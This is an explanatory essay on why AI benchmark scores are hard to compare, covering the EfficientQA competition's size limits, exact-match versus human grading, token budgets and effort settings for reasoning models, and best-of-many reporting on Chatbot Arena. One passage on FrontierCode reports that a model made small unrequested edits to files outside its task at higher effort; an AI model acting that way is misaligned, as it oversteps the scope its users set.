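EfficientQA had four tracks. One had no size limit, one limited systems to 6 GiB, and one limited them to 500 MiB (a GiB and a MiB are slightly larger than a gigabyte and a megabyte). The fourth rewarded the smallest system that answered at least 25% of the questions correctly.

In the three restricted tracks, teams uploaded their systems as Docker images, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. According to EfficientQA's *Efficient Open-Domain Question Answering*, the size of an image included all code, libraries, parameters and data. The organisers ran each image without a network connection, so the system could not call outside services or download anything.

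The organizers also collected a new test set of 1,800 questions and kept it hidden. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) explain in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* that the questions came from the same source as those in Natural Questions, but from a slightly later period. Teams in the unrestricted track eventually received the questions without answers and had about two days to run their systems on their own machines and send back predictions.

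The same DPR baseline scores 41.5% on the usual Natural Questions test set and 36.6% on EfficientQA's hidden one, so an EfficientQA score can't be compared with a score from a paper that used the usual set.

### Text and parameters on one scale

Whether DPR is larger than the organisers' closed-book baseline, T5-XL, depends on the unit of measurement. DPR has three neural networks of about 110 million parameters each, or 330 million in total, while T5-XL has about three billion, nine times as many. On disk, however, DPR is about 13 times larger than T5-XL. *Designing a Minimal Retrieve-and-Read System for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Yang and Seo, 2021) puts the complete DPR system at 77.5 GB, of which the networks take up less than 2%. Nearly all the rest is the Wikipedia text and its index.

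Eighteen teams made 39 submissions. The table gives the leading systems in each track, with sizes from EfficientQA's *unrestricted leaderboard*, and three of the organisers' baselines.

| System | Track | Size | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedQA (Microsoft) | no limit | not given | 54.00% |
| Hybrid (Facebook) | no limit | not given | 53.89% |
| Facebook's Paris and London team | 6 GiB | 5.85 GiB | 53.33% |
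| Soseki (Studio Ousia and Tohoku University) | 6 GiB | 5.63 GiB | 50.17% |
| R2-D2 (Brno University of Technology) | 6 GiB | 5.95 GiB | 47.28% |
| University College London (UCL) and Facebook | 500 MiB | 336 MiB | 33.44% |
| NAVER | 500 MiB | 485 MiB | 32.06% |
| UCL and Facebook, small version | smallest | 29 MiB | 26.78% |
| DPR baseline | no limit | 77.5 GB | 36.6% |
| T5-XL baseline, closed-book | 6 GiB | 5.65 GiB | 27.89% |
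| T5-small baseline, closed-book | 500 MiB | 487 MiB | 17.61% |

The best system under 6 GiB answered 12 fewer questions correctly than the best system of any size, a difference well within chance error. The smaller system scored almost twice as high as T5-XL, the closed-book model of nearly the same size. The best system under 500 MiB also scored almost twice as high as the closed-book T5-small.

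This is good evidence for storing text at these sizes, but the comparison was uneven. The organisers supplied the T5 models as reference systems, while the leading teams all worked on retrieval and had months to improve it. The strongest retrieval systems also used a version of T5 to write their answers, so some of their knowledge may have been in T5's parameters.

### Fitting Wikipedia into 6 GiB

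The Facebook team from Paris and London describes its method in *A Memory Efficient Baseline for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020). Its starting system represented each of 26 million passages with 768 numbers of four bytes each, or 3,072 bytes per passage, which comes to about 80 GB. The team reduced this in three ways:

- **Shorter lists.** It trained the retriever to represent a passage with 256 numbers instead of 768.
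- **Coarser numbers.** It cut each list into 64 pieces of four numbers and replaced each piece with the closest entry in a table of 256 typical pieces. An entry's position in the table fits in one byte, so a passage takes 64 bytes, 48 times fewer than before.
- **Fewer passages.** A simple classifier looked at each article's title and categories and discarded articles that seemed unlikely to answer questions. In the competition system, 18.8 million passages remained.

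Ordinary file compression shrank the text of Wikipedia from about 21 GB to between 3 and 4 GB. In the team's own tests, shrinking the whole system from 81 GB to 5.1 GB lowered its score from 54.7% to 53.6% on Natural Questions and from 73.3% to 71.3% on TriviaQA. Shrinking it further to 2.1 GB lowered the scores much more, to 44.0% and 56.8% respectively.

In *Pruning the Index Contents for Memory Efficient Open-Domain QA* (2021), Fajcik, Docekal and colleagues from Brno discarded far more text. They trained a classifier to recognise passages like those that contain answers to the training questions. The classifier never sees the question that the system has to answer. It kept 1.7 million of 21 million passages, about 8%, and the package shrank from 81 GiB to 6 GiB. The score fell by 2.4 points on Natural Questions, 2.0 on TriviaQA and 3.0 on EfficientQA's public development questions. On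 the hidden test, the team's full system scored 50.33% and the pruned one 47.28%, a similar loss.

The choice of passages strongly affects the score. When the Brno team kept only the passages known to answer training questions, the score fell by about 21 points. The organisers had tried a cruder rule, keeping only the Wikipedia pages linked to training questions, and DPR's score on Natural Questions fell by 6.7 points with a similar number of passages.

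Fajcik and colleagues reasonably ask whether benchmarks that need so little of Wikipedia are really "open". A classifier can guess which passages will be useful because the test questions come from the same source as the training questions and ask about the same kinds of things. A system whose users ask about obscure subjects would probably lose more than three points if 92% of its passages were deleted, so the small losses in the competition are partly due to its questions.

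### Under 500 MiB

NAVER, a South Korean internet company, started from DPR and reduced it step by step. Yang and Seo list the size after each change, along with the score on EfficientQA's development questions:

| Change | Size | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 77,508 MB | 36.8% |
| Keep 1.2 million of 21 million passages | 6,961 MB | 34.1% |
| Represent each passage with 128 numbers instead of 768 | 3,894 MB | 32.7% |
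| Replace the three networks with one small one and train it further | 2,734 MB | 34.4% |
| Store the numbers less precisely and compress the files | 1,634 MB | 34.4% |
| Strip down and compress the software | 484 MB | 34.3% |

The last step was to shrink the operating software, a task unrelated to question answering. The standard libraries took up 1,270 MB, more than twice the size limit, and the team reduced them and the rest of the operating software to 130 MB. A team with a better method but less skill at packaging software could have missed the limit.

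The score also fell less on the development questions, by about 2.5 points, than on the hidden test, where it fell by about 4. One likely reason is that the team had trained its passage filter partly on passages retrieved for the development questions, so the filter was more likely to keep what those questions needed. The team also chose among versions of its model by their development scores. When it repeated the whole procedure on the usual Natural Questions test set, the score fell much more, from 41.5% to 32.6%.

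UCL and Facebook used a small version of RePAQ, which stores question-answer pairs instead of passages. It held 2.3 million generated pairs, plus the Natural Questions data and EfficientQA's development questions. The 29 MiB version had 40,000 generated pairs and smaller models. It scored about one point less than T5-XL, which is nearly 200 times its size.

That result depends on repeated questions more than the system's size suggests. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel's lookup table of training questions scored 26.7% on the usual test. The hidden questions are newer and may repeat fewer training questions, but a store of training questions probably still gets a system much of the way to the 25% threshold. In one example from Min and colleagues, the system was asked who played Apollo Creed in the original *Rocky*, and it answered by finding a stored question about who played him in the first *Rocky*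 film. Keeping the test set hidden stops teams from fitting their systems to it, but doesn't reduce its overlap with the training set.

### What exact match missed

Five people had supplied reference answers to the hidden questions, but five answers can't cover every correct wording. When Choi and Kwiatkowski announced the competition, they gave the example of a question about what type of car a Jeep is, for which "off-road vehicles" and "crossover SUVs" are both good answers. The organisers therefore sent the leading systems' answers to human raters.

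Three raters checked each answer, searching the web if needed, and marked it definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two raters marked it that way. "Possibly correct" covered answers that were right under some reading of the question or at some date. Raters also marked ambiguous questions, so the organisers could calculate separate scores for the unambiguous ones.

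| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | At least possibly correct | Definitely correct, unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedQA | 54.00% | 65.80% | 78.12% | 78.24% |
| Hybrid | 53.89% | 67.38% | 79.88% | 82.65% |
| Facebook, 6 GiB | 53.33% | 65.18% | 76.09% | 79.12% |
| Soseki | 50.17% | 62.01% | 73.83% | 72.94% |
| R2-D2 | 47.28% | 58.96% | 70.33% | 69.71% |
| UCL and Facebook | 33.44% | 39.40% | 47.37% | 42.06% |
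| NAVER | 32.06% | 42.23% | 54.95% | 49.71% |
| UCL and Facebook, small | 26.78% | 32.45% | 41.21% | 28.53% |

When only definitely correct answers were counted, scores rose by 18% to 32% of their original value. Two close pairs swapped places, with Hybrid passing UnitedQA and NAVER passing the UCL and Facebook system.

Min and colleagues examined 50 questions on which raters had accepted an answer as definitely correct although exact match had rejected it. These were the reasons, some of which applied to the same question:

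- **Same meaning (60%).** One system answered "around 930 BCE" where the reference was "about 930 BCE".
- **Ambiguous reference (20%).** A question about the gold woman in a *Guardians of the Galaxy* film could mean the character or the actress.
- **Different level of detail (14%).** For the Broadway opening of *Cats*, the references were "1982" and "7 October 1982", so "October 1982" was wrong.
- **Open-ended question (6%).** One asked for a city in the midwestern United States.
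- **Wrong reference answer (2%).**

Exact match understated the accuracy of NAVER's system most. Among 100 development questions, people accepted 63 of its answers and exact match only 34. The figures for the UCL and Facebook system were 50 and 32. NAVER's system copies its answers word for word from Wikipedia passages. It answered "gt500", for example, where the reference was "Shelby Mustang GT500". The UCL and Facebook system returns stored answers, which come from Natural Questions or from a process trained on it, so they probably match the benchmark's style more often. Comparing systems by exact match alone would therefore favour one that has learned how the benchmark words its answers.

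Neither change in the ranking is certain, though. The percentages for unambiguous questions all correspond to whole numbers out of 340, and Min and colleagues say these questions made up 51.5% of the original set. This implies that the raters marked about 660 questions, not all 1,800. For that many questions, the margin of error for a gap between two systems is about 5 points if their errors are independent. Hybrid's lead of 1.6 points and NAVER's lead of 2.8 are both smaller than that. On the unambiguous questions, NAVER's lead grows to 7.7 points, just above the 7.5-point margin for that smaller set, so NAVER's win is better supported than Hybrid's.

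Min and colleagues report that the systems ranked the same on unambiguous questions as on all questions. Their figures show one small exception, in which Facebook's 6 GiB system moves ahead of UnitedQA by three questions when only unambiguous questions are counted.

Human marking has its own inconsistencies. Pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct, but only 61.3% on whether a question was ambiguous. When the question was who has the most Super Bowl rings, two of the three raters marked "Tom Brady" as definitely correct, although two coaches have more. The three raters each gave a different mark to "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is the right answer if the question is about teams. Human marking is also slow and expensive, which is one reason later papers use language models as judges.

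### What the size limit left out

The competition measured the size of the finished system but not the computation used to build it. The 336 MiB system from UCL and Facebook is small partly because its developers first used larger models to write millions of questions and filter out the bad ones. The rules also let teams train on any public data, so systems could differ in training data as well as in method.

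Speed affected the result only if a system was extremely slow. Google's *Submit to the EfficientQA leaderboard* states that every official run used the same type of machine, with two graphics processors and a six-hour limit. For 1,800 questions, that allows an average of 12 seconds each. The competition ranked a system that needed 10 seconds per question and one that needed a hundredth of a second by accuracy alone, although the slower one would cost far more to run as a public service.

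Disk size doesn't measure working memory either. The organisers measured each package just after it started, when its files could still be compressed. Yang and Seo note that a system may take up more space once it runs.

Disk size is also an imperfect measure of stored knowledge. NAVER entered packages of 485 MiB and 5.78 GiB that both scored 32.06%, and UCL and Facebook entered packages of 157 MiB and 5.87 GiB that both scored 25.78%. The identical scores suggest that each pair was the same system packaged differently. When Lewis and colleagues compared RePAQ with FiD at different sizes, changing the assumptions about compression shifted the two systems' accuracy-versus-size curves relative to each other, but RePAQ could still shrink further than FiD before losing much accuracy.

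Without such a limit, published systems vary enormously in size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey for Efficient Open Domain Question Answering*, compiled the memory use, speed and accuracy of several dozen. Those that search stored material ranged from 0.31 GB to about 2,000 GB:

| System | Memory | Questions per second | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVER's system | 0.31 GB | not given | 32.6% |
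| DPR | 66 GB | 1.6 | 41.5% |
| FiD, large version | 69 GB | 0.5 | 51.4% |
| RePAQ, small model and full index | 220 GB | 1,400 | 40.9% |
| DenSPI, which indexes 60 billion short phrases | 2,003 GB | 2.9 | 8.1% |

The systems rank differently on accuracy, speed and memory. RePAQ is nearly as accurate as DPR and hundreds of times faster, but it uses more than three times as much memory. An EfficientQA-style limit of 100 GB would exclude this version of RePAQ, and a limit of one second per question would exclude FiD. The speeds are only a rough guide, since the survey measured some of them on one graphics card and doesn't say that the others came from the same hardware.

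The survey also defines size differently from the competition, counting the models and the index but not the text or the software. NAVER's system is therefore 0.31 GB in the survey and 0.48 GB under EfficientQA's rule. For DPR, the sizes are 66 GB and 77.5 GB. Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should also consider money, energy and carbon emissions, but acknowledge that some of these are hard to measure precisely.

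A shared test at least prevents the inconsistent reporting that is common in research on efficient language models. Jiang, Dang and Tong (2023), in *A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research*, collected published results for such models and found conflicting scores for the same model on almost every task. About half of the papers that used TriviaQA reported only accuracy, and the other half only F1. On the development questions for Natural Questions' long-answer task, a 2021 model called Poolingformer had the best F1 score in its own paper, 77.5%, but the paper's comparison left out ETC, a 2020 model that had scored 78.2%.

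## Token limits that change which model ranks first

EfficientQA limited the size of a system but hardly limited the computation it used on each question. That computation now varies widely because many language models are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), the ordinary model Phi-4 wrote about 380 tokens per problem, while Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, wrote about 6,070.

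Researchers usually limit the number of tokens a model can generate for each question. If the model reaches the limit before giving its final answer, the scoring program marks the question wrong, however good the reasoning was. Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% when it had enough tokens and 53.5% when limited to 1,024, while ordinary models' scores fell only slightly.

### Four models at seven token budgets

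Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested whether the token budget also changes the ranking of models. They ran four open models: LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen-3 32B and LLaMA-3.3 70B, where the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark at seven budgets, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 56,476 answers.

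These are the top two models on GPQA Diamond at four of the token budgets. The last column gives McNemar's statistic, which is significant above 3.84.

| Token budget | First | Second | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 4.5% | 1.07 |
| 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | 4.56 |
| 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | 9.47 |
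| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | 0.02 |

The smallest model leads at a limit of 512 tokens, the largest at 1,024, and GPT-OSS 20B at 4,096. But GPT-OSS 20B leads by only two questions, which could easily be chance. The smallest model's lead at 512 is weak evidence, because the paper reports twelve such tests and one of them could reach 4.56 by luck.

Blind guessing would have scored 25%, higher than every model at 512 tokens, so the 8B model's 21.2% doesn't mean it knew more science than the 70B model. At budgets this small, the score mostly measures which model reaches an answer before running out of tokens.

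The best evidence that the token limit can change which model ranks first comes from GSM8K. LLaMA-3.3 70B led 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B led Qwen-3 32B 92.3% to 80.2% at 1,024. Both gaps are much larger than chance would explain. On MATH, LLaMA-3.3 70B led clearly from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B's lead at 4,096 was not statistically significant.

### Running out of tokens, or reasoning too long

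Qwen-3 32B ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the GPQA questions even at the largest budget, so it could have scored at most 40.3%, even if all its finished answers were correct. LLaMA-3.3 70B ran out on only 0.5%.

To allow for this, Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models on the questions that all four had finished. At 4,096 tokens, these included 71 GPQA questions. GPT-OSS 20B answered 85.9% of them correctly and Qwen-3 32B 64.8%, so GPT-OSS's lead didn't depend on Qwen's unfinished answers. But these questions were much easier than the rest. GPT-OSS got 61 of the 71 right but only about 40 of the other 127, so the comparison shows little about how Qwen would have done on the hard questions with a higher token limit.

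On the MATH problems, the same check reversed the order. GPT-OSS led across all 500 problems with a 4,096-token limit, but Qwen led on the problems that every model finished. Which model is better on MATH depends on whether the reader cares about accuracy within the token limit or accuracy with enough tokens to finish.

A larger token budget could also hurt a model that reaches the right answer and then changes it as it keeps reasoning. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that LLaMA-3 8B answered 25.8% of GPQA questions correctly at one budget but incorrectly at a larger one. Excluding unfinished answers lowered this to 19.1%, which they call genuine overthinking.

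The experiment's design makes this explanation doubtful. The budget was a software setting that the prompts printed in the paper don't mention, so nothing in a model's input indicated the limit. Because the models also always chose the most probable next token, an answer that finished within 512 tokens should have been the same with a budget of 4,096. Yet in 1,193 pairs of runs, a model finished its answer under both budgets but was correct only under the smaller one.

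Variation in the online services that ran the models seems a more likely cause. LLaMA-3 8B, which three companies ran, produced 712 of the 1,193 pairs. LLaMA-3.3 70B produced 297 with only one company, so switching companies can't be the whole explanation. However, repeated requests to one service can also give different answers. Between 86% and 94% of the affected questions went wrong in this way for only one of the four models. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that overthinking is specific to each model, but random variation would produce the same pattern.

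The study didn't test limits above 4,096 tokens, where Qwen-3 32B would have finished many more answers. It also leaves out models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, because a limit on the visible answer may not limit their hidden reasoning. The strongest models of late 2026 are tested under conditions even further from the study's. Anthropic, for example, allows its models a million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam.

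### Budgets up to 64,000 tokens

In *Budget Internalization* (November 2026), Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues cover part of that gap, though with small models. They tested Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, with budgets of up to 64,000 tokens. They also trained it further on mathematics by reinforcement learning, with a cap of 8,000 tokens per attempt and no reward for attempts that reached the cap without an answer.

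The table shows how often the original model ran out of tokens on GPQA Diamond and how both versions scored on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Token budget | Original model out of tokens, GPQA Diamond | Original model, AIME | Trained model, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8% | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 67.0% | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 16.7% | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 0.5% | 65.4% | 56.5% |
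| 64,000 | 0.0% | 78.8% | 56.5% |

With a budget of about 4,000 tokens, the largest in the August study, the original model finished only 4.2% of its GPQA answers, so its ordinary score can't have been higher than that. To test whether it could already answer by that point, Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted its reasoning when the budget ran out and prompted it for an immediate answer. This raised its score by 56.2 points, to between 56% and 60%.

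Training had shortened the model's answers, and its AIME score stopped improving at 16,000 tokens. A paper that tested both versions only at the training cap of 8,000 tokens would report a gain of 41 points from training. At 64,000 tokens, the trained version scores 22 points lower than the original. Both differences are well outside the margins of error, about 10 points for most of these scores.

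The loss was much smaller on GPQA, where the trained model trailed the original by 2.2 points at 64,000 tokens. The trained model averaged 4,560 tokens per question, compared with 11,150 for the original, so someone paying by the token might well prefer it.

Zavidnyi and colleagues also tested directly whether extra reasoning changes an answer. They took a version of the model trained with a 4,000-token cap, removed its final answer, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. With 64,000 tokens available, its AIME score didn't change and its GPQA score rose by only 2.7 points.

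Larger models also differ in how many tokens they need. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Plus, on mathematics with budgets of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. With 256,000 tokens available, the models' average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini to 18,099 for Qwen. Models that reasoned more briefly tended to lose less accuracy when the budget shrank, and average token use predicted this loss better than accuracy without a tight limit did.

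The token budget matters less when a question depends on knowledge that reasoning can't supply. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the smells of chemical compounds, and none gained more than about two points from longer reasoning. GPT-5, for instance, scored 59.6% at low effort and 61.1% at high effort.

### Effort settings, repeated attempts and teams of agents

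Commercial models often have effort settings, such as "low", "high" and "max", that influence how much they reason. A launch table can therefore compare a new model at its highest effort with rivals at lower effort. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines four models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI launched in one week of September 2026. For Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra contains the same three consecutive scores as Anthropic's table, which Marie takes as strong evidence of copying.

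Anthropic ran that benchmark with its million-token cap and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers, so the copied scores are comparable with a rival's only if the rival tested under similar conditions. Marie notes that Google and Meta said where their comparison scores came from. But the tables still mix results from different test setups.

Several agents working together can use far more compute than one. BrowseComp scores from the June 2026 launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 show how much this matters. R&D World (2026) published them in a table with scores for older models:

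| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4%, set-up not stated | not given |

Opus 4.8 is level with GPT-5.5 when using a single agent and 4.1 points ahead when using several. It also beats the newer Mythos 5 when Opus uses several agents and Mythos uses one. The gains from extra agents are much larger than the corrections Anthropic made to its earlier models' scores for leaked BrowseComp answers.

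Anthropic reported that all the agents in a team ran at maximum effort. In one design, three, five or ten agents shared the task, each with a limit of a million tokens. The team of ten had the same total allowance as a single agent with a limit of ten million, and it scored 4.2 points higher and finished 2.7 times as fast. This comparison is fairly well matched, though the agents may not have used their full allowances.

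The 93.3% came from another design, in which a lead agent could start any number of helpers, each with its own million-token limit. Anthropic's chart shows that token use rose with the number of agents, but the text gives no totals, so a reader can't tell exactly how many more tokens the extra points took.

A system can also try each question several times, as Med-PaLM 2 did with its 44 outputs. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) did this with three open models on BrowseComp and scored them by two rules. "Pass@K" counts a question as correct if at least one of K attempts is right, while "Maj@K" counts it only if the most common answer is right.

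If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

An agent that is right 30% of the time would score 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, if it had four attempts and any correct one counted. But picking out the correct answer requires the reference answers, which the agent doesn't have when it answers a user. Maj@K scores the majority answer, which can be found without them, so it is fairer to compare with another system's ordinary score.

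Even the number of attempts can be a poor measure of compute. *BrowseConf* (2025) describes web agents that try again only when they are unsure of an answer. They averaged 2.06 to 5.72 attempts per question, with accuracy similar to or better than that of methods that always made ten.

### Accuracy as a curve

Researchers can test a model at several token budgets instead of one and plot accuracy against tokens or cost. The British government's AI Security Institute recommends this for AI agents in *More compute, more capability*. It found that raising the budget on Humanity's Last Exam from one million to as many as five million tokens improved results by about 22%. On HealthBench, the benchmark of written answers to health questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model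 can do.

AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. A comparison at a small token budget may therefore understate a newer model's lead, even if every model gets the same budget.

Anthropic published such curves for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Two charts, one with search and other tools and one without, plot accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam against average cost per question at effort levels from low to max. The runs had the million-token cap, so even the max-effort scores may be lower bounds if AISI's finding applies to this model and its software.

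Coding tests show how such curves can change a comparison. On CursorBench, Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored 68.0% at $3.53 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort scored 67.2% at $5.69. The scores were nearly equal, but Fable 5.1 cost 38% less.

The curves of the strongest models can also cross. On another coding test, FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scored slightly above its predecessor, Fable 5, at low and medium effort but below it from high effort upward. The reversal happened because Fable 5.1 sometimes made small unrequested changes at higher effort, and the test fails any solution that edits files outside the task, not because the model ran short of tokens.

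Some independent testers publish cost beside the score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks Anthropic's November 2026 model first of 74 on a combined index, with a score of 65. The model also cost $26.54 per task, the highest of the 73 models ranked by cost, and used 275 million output tokens for the whole index, compared with a median of 72.8 million. These figures cover only one effort setting, and readers would need the same figures at lower effort to see how much of the lead depends on the spending.

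Whether scores are plotted against cost or tokens also matters. A cost curve shifts when a company changes its prices, and Anthropic's cost figures include an estimated discount for text that the service has already processed. A token curve avoids both problems but counts a token from a very large model the same as one from a small model, although the large model usually needs much more computation to produce it.

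## Publishing only the best of many submissions

Two teams can test on the same questions, search the same text and use the same token budget, and still publish scores that aren't comparable. One team may have run its system once, while the other tried ten versions and published only the highest score. This selective reporting inflates scores even if no run involved cheating.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

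A test score combines a system's true accuracy with chance error. A team that picks the highest of several scores tends to pick a version that was lucky on the test questions.

Suppose a team builds ten equally good variants of a system, each of which would answer 50% of all possible questions correctly. It tests them on 1,000 questions, where a score of 50% has a standard error of 1.58 points. The chance that all ten variants score 50% or less is only about one in a thousand, so the best score is almost always too high. Its average is

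expected best score = p + m × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of questions and m is the average size of the largest of several random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, m is 1.54:

0.50 + 1.54 × 0.0158 = 0.524

The team would publish a score of about 52.4%, which is 2.4 points above the variant's true accuracy. On 1,000 new questions, the same variant would score 50% on average.

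The gain grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as the test gets longer. These are the expected gains in points for equally good variants with a true accuracy of 50%:

| Variants tried | 198 questions (GPQA Diamond) | 1,000 questions | 3,610 questions (Natural Questions, open-domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

On Bamboogle's 125 questions, ten variants would gain about 7 points.

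The calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent. Variants of one system tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores differ less by chance. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the gain from picking the best of ten variants on 1,000 questions would be 1.7 points instead of 2.4.

Real variants also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as luckier. Suppose the true accuracies of the ten variants varied as much as chance error does, with a standard deviation of 1.58 points. The best score would then be about 3.4 points above the variants' average, and half of that lead would come from real quality. On a retest with new questions, the winner would keep only that half. The argument over Chatbot Arena, the best-documented case of this problem, is largely about how much of the winner's lead is real and how much is chance.

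### How Chatbot Arena rates models

Chatbot Arena is a public website, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, where a user types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed language models. The user votes for the better answer, and the site calls each such contest a battle. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength π and assumes that

P(model i beats model j) = π_i ÷ (π_i + π_j)

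Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. This accounts for some models facing harder opponents, and it can rank two models that have never met if they share opponents. The published Arena score is a logarithm of the strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their battles.

### The 2025 audit

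In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants under code names, saw the scores privately and published only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, or 43 counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

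The Arena didn't publish who owned the anonymous models, so the researchers asked the models which company had made them. They accepted an answer only if a model gave it consistently, but they acknowledge that some attributions may be wrong.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at the AI company Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study began after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals. Cohere therefore had something to gain from the criticism, although much of the evidence comes from public data that others can check.

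The audit used simulation to estimate the benefit of private testing, and the paper gives two different results. In a summary, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 variants raises it by about 50. By the same arithmetic as in the question-answering example, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for the larger gain and about 27 for the smaller one.

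The researchers also tried the practice in March 2025 by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. A company that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise, though the expected gain with two copies is only about 6 points.

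They then entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had done about equally well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. Variants with a standard deviation of 27 points would produce a gap of roughly this size. This makes the 50-point estimate more believable than the 100-point one, but a single pair of models is weak evidence for either.

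### Unequal access to votes and prompts

A company can keep every prompt that Arena users send to a model it runs on its own service, so testing more variants also gives it more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A company's share also depends on how often the site shows its models. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

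To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested each version on MMLU.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU |
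|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the model didn't get better at answering MMLU's exam questions. It apparently learned to give the kind of answer the judge preferred on Arena-style prompts. The gain may not be the same for large companies, which already have plenty of conversations from their own users to train on.

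### The organisers' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects most of the audit's conclusions. The organisers' strongest objection is to the audit's simulation. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the researchers drew scores at random from a bell curve, so the size of the gain depended entirely on the width they chose for the curve. The note also argues that the simulation mixed up the gain from finding a truly better variant, which is part of a benchmark's job, with the gain from chance, which is the only part that counts as bias.

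In the organisers' own simulation of identical variants, initialised with real Arena data, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. They add that this bias disappears as new users vote.

A rough calculation supports the figure of 11. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, an Arena score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high. After 1,000 votes, the excess would be about 25 points. Most of a 50- or 100-point gain would therefore have to come from real differences between the variants. The main text of the audit's May 2025 version describes a simulation that generates battles and applies the Bradley–Terry model, and this answers part of the objection.

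New votes correct for lucky selection only if they replace the old ones or greatly outnumber them. If a score combined 3,000 votes from the selection stage with 3,000 later ones, about half of the margin gained by luck would remain.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. The site had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The organisers had published their rules on unreleased models in March 2024, but they also promised to state explicitly in future that every developer could test several variants, so smaller teams may not have known this. The audit found no private variants from academic laboratories.

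The organisers made other objections too:

- **Identical copies.** The scores of the two Aya-Vision-8B copies had overlapping margins of error, so they gave no evidence of a real difference in rank.
- **Training on Arena data.** The experiment used 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so it doesn't show what would happen with human voters.
- **Open models.** The audit had put their share of the leaderboard at 8.8%, while official statistics gave 40.9%. The lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. In the May version, fully open-source and open-weight models together received 38.6% of the data, so the two sides nearly agree on this point.
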